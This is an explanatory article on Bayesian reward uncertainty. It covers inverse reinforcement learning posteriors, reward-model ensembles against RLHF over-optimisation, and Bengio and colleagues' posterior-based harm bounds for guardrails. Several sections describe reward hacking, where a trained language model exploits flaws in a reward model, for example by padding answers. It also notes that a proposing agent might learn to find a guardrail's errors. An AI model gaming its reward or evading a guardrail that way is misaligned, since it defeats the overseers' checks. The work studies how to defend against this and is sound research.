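The policy with the highest true return does worse on the worst 10% of the posterior than every ValueWalk and QVIRL policy in the table, and only a little better than random. This is because at least 39 of the 64 squares appear in no demonstration, so the posterior there is wide and includes many negative rewards. The best policy was computed from the true reward, so it crosses these squares whenever they are good. A system that knows only the demonstrations cannot tell whether crossing them is safe or reckless.

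Suppose a square that nobody visited has a true reward of +2, and its posterior is still the prior, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3. The worst 10% of that distribution averages −6.3. The best policy collects 2 points there, but its CVaR counts the square as a loss of 6.3 points. Such losses accumulate over a route, but if the rewards are independent, the loss for the whole route is smaller than the sum of the losses for each square, because the same hypothesis is rarely the worst one for every square.

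A low CVaR therefore means that the demonstrations don't justify the policy, even if the policy is excellent. A posterior check that rejects it is working as intended, but the rejection here means scoring about 76 points instead of 100. More demonstrations in the right squares would reduce this loss.

### What the errors do to a safety query

**The posterior is too narrow.** If any reward below −5 counts as forbidden, an unvisited square with the same posterior as before has a 9% probability of being forbidden. If an approximation shrinks the standard deviation from 3 to 1, that probability falls to 0.003%, and a robot that accepts risks of up to 1% will enter. The mean is the same in both cases, so checking the average reward would not reveal the error. AVRIL's result on the nine-square grid was much more extreme. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50, the probability of a reward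 below −30 is 27%, but with a standard deviation of 0.2 it is effectively zero.

The original version of AVRIL has a second problem with such squares because it updates the reward only in states that appear in the demonstrations. When Bajgar and colleagues tried it on the grid with the −30 hazard, it rated the hazard no worse than most other squares, because the demonstrators had avoided that square. Their detour was evidence, as in the park, but using it requires knowing that the direct path led through the hazard. A version of AVRIL that uses knowledge of how the environment works corrected this, but its distributions were still too narrow.

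**There are too few samples.** Suppose tasks that forbid a certain state have 1% of the posterior probability. There is a 61% chance that 50 independent samples include none of these tasks, and the query then returns a probability of zero. Showing that the probability is below 0.1% takes 2,995 samples, by the same calculation that gave 59 in the previous section.

Researchers often use far fewer draws. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 200 for each posterior, usually thinned to 50. In their later work on the PAC guarantee, Bajgar and colleagues collected between 200 and 1,000 and kept every second one. These numbers may be enough for choosing the next question, but they are small for ruling out a rare danger. A random walk can also stay near one group of hypotheses and never reach another, in which case running it longer may not help.

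**The shape is wrong.** A Gaussian assigns some probability to every possible reward, so QVIRL never misses a hypothesis by bad luck. But its tail probabilities depend on the assumed shape. Suppose lava has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of having a reward of −50. A Gaussian with the same mean (−2.5) and standard deviation (10.9) puts the probability of a reward below −40 at 0.03% instead of 5%. The QVIRL team observed a milder form of this problem on the nine-square grid, where the Gaussians roughly matched the mean and spread of the true reward distributions, but many of the true distributions were skewed towards bad values.

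**AVRIL treats the states separately.** Suppose a route crosses ten unvisited squares of the same unfamiliar terrain, each with a mean reward of −1 and a standard deviation of 3. If their rewards are independent, the probability of losing more than 40 points is 0.08%. If all ten squares have the same unknown reward, the probability is 16%. AVRIL gives each state its own variance and no correlations, so its answer would be near 0.08%. QVIRL can represent the correlations, but the 100 grids hardly tested this ability because the team had drawn every square's reward independently.

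### Training where the demonstrator never went

In a small grid, QVIRL compares its rewards with the prior on every square. With continuous states, such as the position and speed of a spacecraft, it can only compare them at a sample of points. If these points all come from the demonstrations, nothing controls the network's outputs elsewhere, including its uncertainty about unvisited states. The QVIRL paper therefore recommends adding auxiliary states, for example from runs of the policy being trained, from recordings of other behaviour or at random. For a safety query, the auxiliary states must include the kind of state that the query is about. If the query is about lava, for example, a robot's own runs through dirt and grass are not enough, because they contain no lava.

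In a grid, Bayes' rule determines how much weight the prior has relative to the demonstrations. With continuous states, where the posterior is approximated from sampled points, the team again has to set that weight by hand. Nobody has compared the resulting spread with the true posterior on the larger tasks.

The team uses a small grid to show why this spread matters. The learner knows every reward except that of one square, which lies on a short cut to the goal. Its prior for that reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After one demonstration, consistent with either route being best, the short cut has an expected value of 8.0 and the way round 5.2, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the unknown square. A cautious robot that subtracts two standard deviations from the reward values the short cut at 2.7 and goes round. If QVIRL had reported a quarter of that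 spread, the short cut would have scored about 6.7, and the cautious robot would have crossed too.

### Larger tasks

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also tests QVIRL on Lunar Lander (the spacecraft task), a simulated highway and two Atari games. On the first two, QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. All of the methods reached that level when given 15 demonstrations for the spacecraft and three for the highway.

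On Atari, QVIRL learned from the raw pixels of 20 demonstrations. It averaged 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that keeps a single estimate, and −5.2 and 658 for AVRIL. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders, so computing a posterior is now practical for games like these. These scores are returns, so they show that a policy based on the posterior plays well, but not whether a 2% probability of harm is accurate. The team had no reference posterior for these games to check against.

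The results on choosing questions are more relevant to safety queries, because choosing good questions requires knowing where the uncertainty is. In the random grids, each method selected up to 30 starting points for new demonstrations. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. Bajgar and colleagues had also found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions. On Lunar Lander, QVIRL's questions led to much better policies than randomly chosen ones.

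## Does averaging over reward models help with language models?

Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is therefore a learned task hypothesis, and the standard method uses only one.

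If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the reward model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer from the difference between their scores, with the formula that Bayesian REX applied to pairs of finished game runs (β is 1 here). The language model π then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the language model before this training. The second term penalises departures from it, and τ sets how heavily.

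### Where the score and the quality part ways

As a language model trains against a reward model, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this. Because asking people to rate every answer is expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained a language model against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

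The cause is similar to that of the lava problem. People rate answers that the original language model wrote, and training then moves the model towards different ones. The best policy for the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^(r/τ). Suppose the original model would write some strange answer once in a million attempts, so almost certainly no rater has seen it. Suppose also that the reward model scores it 10 points above the usual answer. With τ = 1, the trained model writes the strange answer about 2% of the time. With τ = 0.5, it writes it almost every time.

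The strange answer may deserve its score, but the comparisons don't show this. For example, if the better answers in the data also tended to be longer, then "people want complete answers" and "people want long answers" predict the same choices. The two hypotheses make different predictions about a long answer full of padding, and if the reward model has learned the second one, training will lead the language model to that answer.

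### Four ways to score an answer with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds. It serves as a crude posterior in which each member is an equally weighted hypothesis. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the members' scores R₁ to R_k. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three are special cases or approximations of a fourth, the entropic risk measure from the discussion of cautious agents.

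The table applies them to an invented example with ten members. All ten score an ordinary answer 1. Eight score a doubtful answer 4, and the other two score it −4.

| Method | Formula | Score of the doubtful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i$ | 2.4 |
| Worst case | $\min_i R_i$ | −4 |
| Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 | $\text{mean} - \lambda\,\text{variance}$ | −2.7 |
| Entropic, τ = 1 | $-\tau\log\big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\tau}\big)$ | −2.4 |

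Only the mean scores the doubtful answer higher than the ordinary one. A reward model drawn from the ten would do so with probability 0.8.

Hahami and colleagues derive the entropic score by imagining an adversary who can shift weight towards low-scoring members, subject to a penalty of τ times the KL divergence. The adversary's best choice gives member i a weight proportional to e^(−R_i/τ). With τ = 10, the two critics' share rises from 20% to 36%, and with τ = 1 it rises to 99.9%. The score approaches the mean as τ grows and the worst case as τ shrinks. If the scores are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance-penalised score with λ = 1/(2τ).

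The scores in the example are far from Gaussian, so the variance formula fails when τ is small. With τ = 0.25 it gives −18.1, while the entropic score is −3.6 and no member scored the answer below −4.

In this derivation, caution has to come from the adversary. Hahami and colleagues also consider treating e^(R/τ) as the likelihood that an answer is optimal and averaging it over the members. The score is then τ log((1/k) Σ e^(R_i/τ)), which is 3.8 for the doubtful answer. This is higher than the mean, so uncertainty raises the score.

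They propose using the same τ for the adversary as for the KL penalty in training, which removes the need to tune λ. They ran no experiments, and the rule may set λ far higher than people do in practice. Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best when they selected answers with an ensemble. In a separate experiment they trained with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the rule would set λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues say that the two values of τ need not be equal, and that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. With five ensemble members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

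### What ensembles achieved in 2023 and 2024

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with open models. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same 46,000 prompts. They tested both clean labels and labels with 25% flipped, because human raters disagree about 25% of the time.

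They optimised in two ways. The first was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. Optimisation is stronger with a larger n, and they used values up to 12,500. The second was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changed the language model itself over 3,000 steps.

- With best-of-n, all three ensemble scores raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model with clean labels, and by 70% to 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalised scores showed no over-optimisation. The mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.
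- With PPO, the two cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only in combination with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which had no notable effect on performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and that made the final answers considerably worse.

So averaging helped, and caution helped more. But the gold model used as the judge was another reward model, built in much the same way as the ones under test, so any mistake it shares with the ensemble would not show up in these results.

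An ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an alternative that needs less of both, a single reward model with three output layers, called heads, on a shared network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the three heads reached about the same gold score under PPO as three separate models, and both did better than a reward model with one head. Training the three heads also took one pass through the training data instead of three.

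### When every member makes the same mistake

Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal only the mistakes that some members avoid. Hahami and colleagues report that *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found benefits from ensembles in both best-of-n and PPO, but also that members can share the same failures. They also report that, in this study, using the worst-case score could work less well than using the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members too similar.

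The way people build ensembles makes this likely. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the five members started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the initial values of the last layer and the order of the data. If longer answers usually won in those comparisons, all five can learn to reward length, and they will then all score the padded answer highly.

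Suppose each of five reward models in an ensemble misses a given fault with probability 0.3. If the misses are independent, all five miss it in 0.24% of cases. But if one fault in ten exploits something that every member has learned, the worst-case score misses at least 10% of faults, however many members there are. Training against the ensemble makes this worse because it steers the language model towards answers that all the members overrate.

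### A posterior over a few of the weights

A second approach keeps one reward model and computes how uncertain its weights are. In the simplest version, a frozen language model turns each answer into a list of numbers z, and the score is a weighted sum θᵀz. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/ρ on each weight, the *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the best-fit weights, whose width depends on how sharply the posterior falls off around them:

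$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, H^{-1}), \qquad H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} w\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \rho I$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ describe the preferred and the rejected answer, and w is largest for pairs that the model finds hard to separate. The standard deviation of an answer's score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

A cautious system can subtract a multiple of u from the best-fit score.

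This uncertainty grows for unfamiliar answers, as we would want in an unvisited state. Suppose z has two entries, ρ is 1 and w is fixed at 1, and that in each of 100 comparisons the two answers differed by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second. The first weight then has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the second weight's stays at its prior value of 1. If a new answer has a 5 in the second entry, its score has a standard deviation of at least 5, although that entry doesn't affect its best-fit score. The lava weight in inverse reward design kept its prior for the same reason. But the frozen network has to represent what is new about the answer. If the answer's z looks like that of a familiar answer, u stays small, which is how the classifier in Lavaland hid the lava.

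The Laplace approximation can also cover more of the network when combined with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the large weight matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each one. The approximation then applies only to the few weights in the thin matrices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) credits this technique with better calibration and describes a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues that used it to reduce over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. The 2026 paper's own method infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples given at the time of use, so a user can redirect the reward model without retraining it.

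### Do the uncertainty estimates mean anything?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the uncertainty estimates themselves, whereas most of this work tests whether one method improves the language model. The paper covers the Laplace method on a linear last layer, an ensemble of small heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The reward models were built on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on versions of Qwen3 already tuned as reward models. They were trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with a known better answer.

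Their main measure rewards confidence when a model ranks a pair correctly and penalises it when the model is wrong. The Laplace method came first in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads on one dataset. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave it frozen did much better when it was already a reward model.

For the two Qwen3 models whose calibration the team plotted, the predicted preference probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The bound error counts only bounds that are too tight, so even an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The team didn't train any language model against these scores.

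They also point out that the variance of an ensemble can indicate great uncertainty where there is none. Adding 10 points to every score leaves all comparisons unchanged, so two members can agree on every ranking and still differ by 10 points on every answer. Their training therefore pulls each member's scores towards zero.

### Two Bayesian reward models from 2026

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write the score as θᵀΦ, where θ is how strongly an answer activates each of 1,024 factors and Φ is the weight of each factor. Both are non-negative and have probability distributions. The prior favours values near zero, so that few factors matter and accidental ones, such as length, drop out.

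The table shows how often each reward model ranked pairs correctly after training on 40,000 comparisons. InfoRM is an earlier method designed to filter irrelevant information out of the network.

| Share ranked correctly (%) | Single model | Ensemble of three, mean | InfoRM | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B: pairs like the training data | 68.8 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 2B: RewardBench | 64.5 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
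| Gemma 2 2B: pairs like the training data | 74.5 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B: RewardBench | 75.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 79.7 |

The ensemble gained little over a single model, and the new method gained more. On pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers, the gold score fell behind the ordinary reward model's own score as n grew, but it kept up with the new model's score.

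The results for whole language models are harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues trained two of them with PPO and report large gains in average accuracy over eight benchmarks, but the averages they print for the comparison models do not match the individual scores. When recomputed from those scores, the first model's average rises from 67.5% to 75.0%, mostly because of two benchmarks. The second model's average rises from 62.1% to 62.3%, and training with four of the five rival reward models gives a higher average. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers, and on average they preferred the trained model in 51% and the untrained one in 31%. This comparison doesn't show whether training with an ordinary reward model would have worked as well.

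It is also doubtful how much of this is due to a posterior. The standard objective for approximating a posterior this way gives the prior a weight of 1, but Duan and colleagues use 0.00001 because that gave the best accuracy. As they describe it, their method also doesn't lower an answer's score when the distribution over that score is wide.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, stay closer to Bayes' rule. Their reward model judges unfinished solutions to problems with images, and its score is the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Several heads each predict this probability, r_m. If the language model completes the solution N times and succeeds K times, head m gets the weight

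$$\alpha_m \propto \big[r_m^{K}(1-r_m)^{N-K}\big]^{1/\tau_1}\, e^{-r_m/\tau_2}$$

The bracket is the likelihood of the results, and the last factor is the adversary's tilt towards low scores. Suppose three heads predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three of four attempts succeed. Equal weights give a score of 0.60, the likelihood alone (with τ₁ = 1) raises it to 0.69, and adding the tilt (with τ₂ = 0.5) lowers it to 0.61.

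A new problem has no attempts to count, so a small network predicts the part of the weights that depends on the likelihood. The network learns from held-out examples from the same dataset, and its predictions may be worst on the problems where the weights matter most.

The team built the reward model on InternVL3-8B and tested it on four benchmarks. The average gap between predicted and observed success rates was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard reward model. That is a substantial improvement in calibration, but the gap is still wide for a probability that someone might use to decide whether to go ahead. Using the model to choose the best of 16 solutions gave the right answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for the standard reward model, 55.7% for the best rival and 54.3% for a simple vote among the solutions.

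### Can a reward model answer a safety query?

Reward model scores have no natural zero, so a safety query needs a reference answer, such as a refusal. Suppose all ten members in the example score a refusal at 1. The eight that score the doubtful answer highly give a probability of 0.953 that a rater would prefer it to the refusal, and the other two give 0.007. The average is 0.76, which leaves a 24% chance that the rater would prefer the refusal. Using only one of the eight would give a 5% chance.

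The *RewardUQ* team checked predicted preference probabilities against observed frequencies, but their plots pool all the pairs in RewardBench, so they don't show whether a figure like 24% would be right for a kind of harm missing from the training comparisons. Coste and colleagues measured quality under optimisation, Duan and colleagues mostly measured how well reward models rank pairs, and Qiao and colleagues checked predictions of whether a solution will be correct. Raters can also prefer a harmful answer that reads well, so predicting their preferences is not the same as predicting safety.

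The nearest evidence comes from the safety part of RewardBench, where a reward model has to rank two answers to a sensitive request. In tests by Duan and colleagues, averaging three reward models made practically no difference. A single Gemma 2B reward model ranked 59.9% of the pairs correctly and the ensemble 58.8%. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 80.9% and 81.1%. With ten times as much training data, the ensemble's advantage was 0 points for Gemma 2B and 0.6 points for Gemma 2 2B. Their own model did better on the smaller dataset, with 80.9% for Gemma 2B and 85.3% for Gemma 2 2B. However, one of its factors responds most strongly to a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon, and according to GPT-5, which they used to interpret the factors, it also responds to instructions for violence. Since no weight can be negative, the factor raises the score of both kinds of answer.

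A direct test would be to leave one kind of harm out of the comparisons and then estimate the probability that answers of that kind are acceptable. Qiao and colleagues did something similar for mathematics, training a standard reward model on everything except one set of geometry problems. It made much larger errors on those problems than on familiar ones.

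## Can a posterior over theories bound the probability of harm?

In the park example, averaging over four hypotheses gave a probability of 0.444 that lava is forbidden. That is the right figure for a bet, but it guarantees nothing, because the lava is either forbidden or permitted. A developer who wants to promise that a system will rarely cause harm must find an upper bound on the true probability of harm without knowing which hypothesis is true.

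Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive bounds on the probability of harm from a posterior over hypotheses, which they call theories. Each theory is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations come about, not only of what a person wants, and it also gives each possible action a probability of harm. Harm is an event that either happens or doesn't. They aim to build a *guardrail*, a check that runs before each action and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

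### The committee

The paper uses the example of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging the estimates amounts to a vote with equal weights. The vote works if most members agree with the correct one, but it can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority.

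Suppose nine of ten members put the probability that an action causes harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so a guardrail that blocks actions when the average is above 10% would allow this one, even if the tenth member is right and the true probability is 60%. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate can't make this mistake if one of the ten members is correct, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct one.

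If each member is equally likely to be right, 6.9% is the correct probability of harm from taking the action once. But an agent acts many times, and the same theory is true each time, so there is a 90% chance that about 1% of such actions cause harm and a 10% chance that 60% do.

Real theories also differ in how well they explain the data, so a bound has to take their posterior probabilities into account. A rule that used the highest estimate over every conceivable theory would block nearly everything, as the worst-case rule did with lava. CVaR avoids this by averaging over the worst part of the posterior. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

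### Independent observations

The simpler of the two results assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, which the true theory describes. The candidate theories must form a list, possibly infinite, in which no two theories make identical predictions. The true theory must be on the list with a prior probability above zero. Then, with probability 1, its posterior probability tends to 1, and from some observation N onwards it is the most probable theory.

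The proof uses Doob's 1949 theorem that, if the true theory is drawn from the prior, the posterior converges on it, except perhaps for a set of theories with a total prior probability of zero. A theory with a positive prior can't belong to such a set.

Each observation multiplies the odds of the true theory against a rival by the ratio of the probabilities that the two theories gave that observation. The posterior converges because the logarithm of this ratio is positive on average. Suppose an action causes an accident 10% of the time, and a rival theory puts this at 20%. Starting from even odds, the average log-odds correspond to 100 to 1 after about 125 observations. If the rival puts it at 11%, this takes about 8,800.

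The bound comes from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Writing h(τ) for the probability of harm that theory τ gives to the proposed action, and D for the data, the cautious theory is

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\,h(\tau)$$

Once the true theory τ* has the highest posterior, h(τ*) is at most h(τ̃). The proof takes one line:

$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

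The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than τ*, and the right one holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*|D) gives the bound. In the committee, all ten posteriors are equal, so the rule picks the tenth member and returns 60%.

The bound also tightens with more data. Once the rival theories together hold less than 0.1% of the posterior, their products are below 0.001. For any action whose true probability of harm is at least 1%, the cautious theory is then the true theory, and the bound is exact.

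Before observation N, the bound can fail. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 8%, and another has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 60%. Multiplying each posterior by the predicted probability of harm gives 0.072 and 0.06, so the guardrail uses the first theory's 8%, even if the second theory is true. Nobody can tell from the data whether N has passed, because that would require knowing which theory is true.

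### Observations that depend on earlier ones

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it tries next depends on what it has seen. Bengio and colleagues therefore also consider theories that assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations. In this setting, the posterior is no longer guaranteed to converge on the true theory. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.2 and gives the first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival gives it a probability of 1. If the two theories assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards, that observation lowers the true theory's posterior to 0.012, and no later evidence can raise it.

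The true theory rarely falls very far, though. Let W be 1 divided by its posterior, so that W is large when the posterior is small. If the true theory gives the next observation z the probability P*(z), and the average over all theories gives it m(z), Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/P*(z). Under the true theory, the expected value of the new W is

$$\sum_{z:\,P^*(z)>0} P^*(z)\,W\,\frac{m(z)}{P^*(z)} \;=\; W \sum_{z:\,P^*(z)>0} m(z)\;\le\; W$$

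So W never increases on average. For example, suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.2 and gives an event a probability of 0.5, while its rival gives it 0.9. W starts at 5, then rises to 8.2 if the event happens or falls to 1.8 if it doesn't. These two outcomes are equally likely under the true theory, so the average is still 5.

Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a price can't have more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, because buying it and selling at that point would then be profitable on average. This result, Ville's inequality (1939), implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that lower limit is 0.01, and the posterior in the example with the early observation nearly falls that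 low.

The limit leads directly to a harm bound. Since the posterior of τ* is at least δP(τ*), with P(τ*) as its prior, the true probability of harm is at most

$$\max_{\tau}\ \frac{P(\tau\mid D)\,h(\tau)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

This number is often above 1, which makes it useless. In the paper's better version, we rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep the set of those whose posterior is at least a share α of the running total up to and including themselves. If α is below δP(τ*), the true theory's posterior stays above α at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the running total is at most 1, this keeps the true theory in the set, and the highest harm estimate in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

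The following invented posterior shows how α changes the answer.

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 2% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 5% |
| D | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 40% |
| E | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 90% |

The average probability of harm over all five theories is 4.1%. With α = 0.1, the set contains A, B and C, and the bound is 5%. With α = 0.02, it also contains D, and the bound is 40%. If the true theory has a prior of 0.2 and we accept a 5% chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.01. At α = 0.009, the set contains all five theories, and the bound is 90%. The simpler formula gives 0.016/0.01 = 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

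This guarantee holds at every step and for every proposed action, whereas the one for independent data holds only after a waiting time. But it requires a value for the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows, and assuming a lower value makes the guardrail more cautious.

### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a problem small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten slot machines. Each machine has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. A machine's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and each payout varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible vectors and updates them after every payout. It usually picks machines it expects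 to pay well.

If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected average reward of the best machine, which works out to about 4.1 from the set-up. A machine that pays 4.1 on average explodes half the time, and one that pays 2.1 explodes about 2% of the time. The most rewarding machines are therefore also the most dangerous, similar to the conflict between a company's profits and safety.

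The researchers compared four guardrails, each of which blocked a machine if its estimated probability of exploding was above a limit C:

- the bound for independent data, although the data here were dependent
- the bound from the set of theories, with various values of α
- the average over the posterior
- a "cheating" guardrail that knew the hidden vector

An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail blocked every machine. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

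The averaging guardrail had no explosions when C was small. When C was larger it had many, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. With α close to 1, the set of theories was small and the guardrail rarely blocked anything. This increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 explosions were frequent enough to reduce it. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Intermediate values of α performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The bound for independent data was about as cautious as the set with a low α.

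The starting position shows why the cautious guardrails did so little. With a low enough α, the set at first contains all 1,024 vectors, including the one where every feature adds reward. The guardrail then estimates an 82% chance that a machine with five features will explode, compared with 15% when averaging over all the vectors. At C = 0.1, it allows only machines with at most two features. In about 57% of episodes no machine would qualify, so the episode would end before the first choice.

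Even perfect knowledge did not make the agent safe at C = 0.1, because C limits the risk of each step. The paper points out that 25 steps with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. To keep the risk of a whole episode at 5%, C would have to be about 0.002.

A separate test without explosions or blocking measured how often the bound from the set was at least as high as the true probability. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(τ*), which is negative here for any α above about 0.001. For larger α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed. But when machines had a true 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. Most of the successes came from less dangerous machines, where a mistake would have mattered less.

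The experiment drew the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. This favours the averaging guardrail, because its estimates are then right on average across episodes. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about cases where the prior gives the true theory too little weight, which is where extra caution should help most.

### Objections to the bounds

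The proofs assume an exact posterior, but nobody has a Bayesian oracle that can supply one. In a forum post that reproduces Bengio's summary of the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), a co-author anticipates the objection that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and agrees with it. The co-author says this may require solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about the world instead of what a person would say. The co-author recommends treating the goal as a safety case that includes proofs, rather than as a proof of safety.

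The paper's proposed remedy is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior. Bengio argues that more computing power would then improve safety, because the estimates approach the true posterior as computation grows, without needing unlimited data. The network would still make errors, which the agent that proposes the actions might learn to find, and the paper lists this as an open problem. The set of plausible theories is also much harder to compute than the posterior, and the guardrail has to search that set for the most cautious theory while the agent is running.

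**The true theory must have some prior weight.** Bengio and colleagues give an example where it has none. A coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The log-odds between the two theories then follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which favours one of the wrong theories by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The posterior later swings to the other theory, and it never settles.

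An unsigned forum draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that nobody can check this condition independently. Confirming that the list contains a theory that is correct at the level of detail that matters for harm would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the original safety problem. The draft also says the bound offers no fallback if the condition fails.

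The paper also has a weaker convergence result for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations. This doesn't ensure a good estimate of harm, since a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare accident. The paper suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, which might remove the need for one theory that models everything correctly.

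Enlarging the list makes it more likely to contain the truth but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down. A theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so with δ = 0.05, α must be below 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would have to consider a huge number of far-fetched theories, and at least one of them is likely to predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data comes in. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

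The paper doesn't calculate N, the time to convergence, but it says that additional assumptions about the prior and the theories would give convergence rates. The bound for dependent data avoids this problem but is more cautious.

**Someone has to define harm.** The developers don't have to write a safety rule, but they need a data source with information about harm, and the paper leaves building one to future work. If they describe harm in ordinary language, the posterior can cover several readings of the description, so the system doesn't commit to a wrong one.

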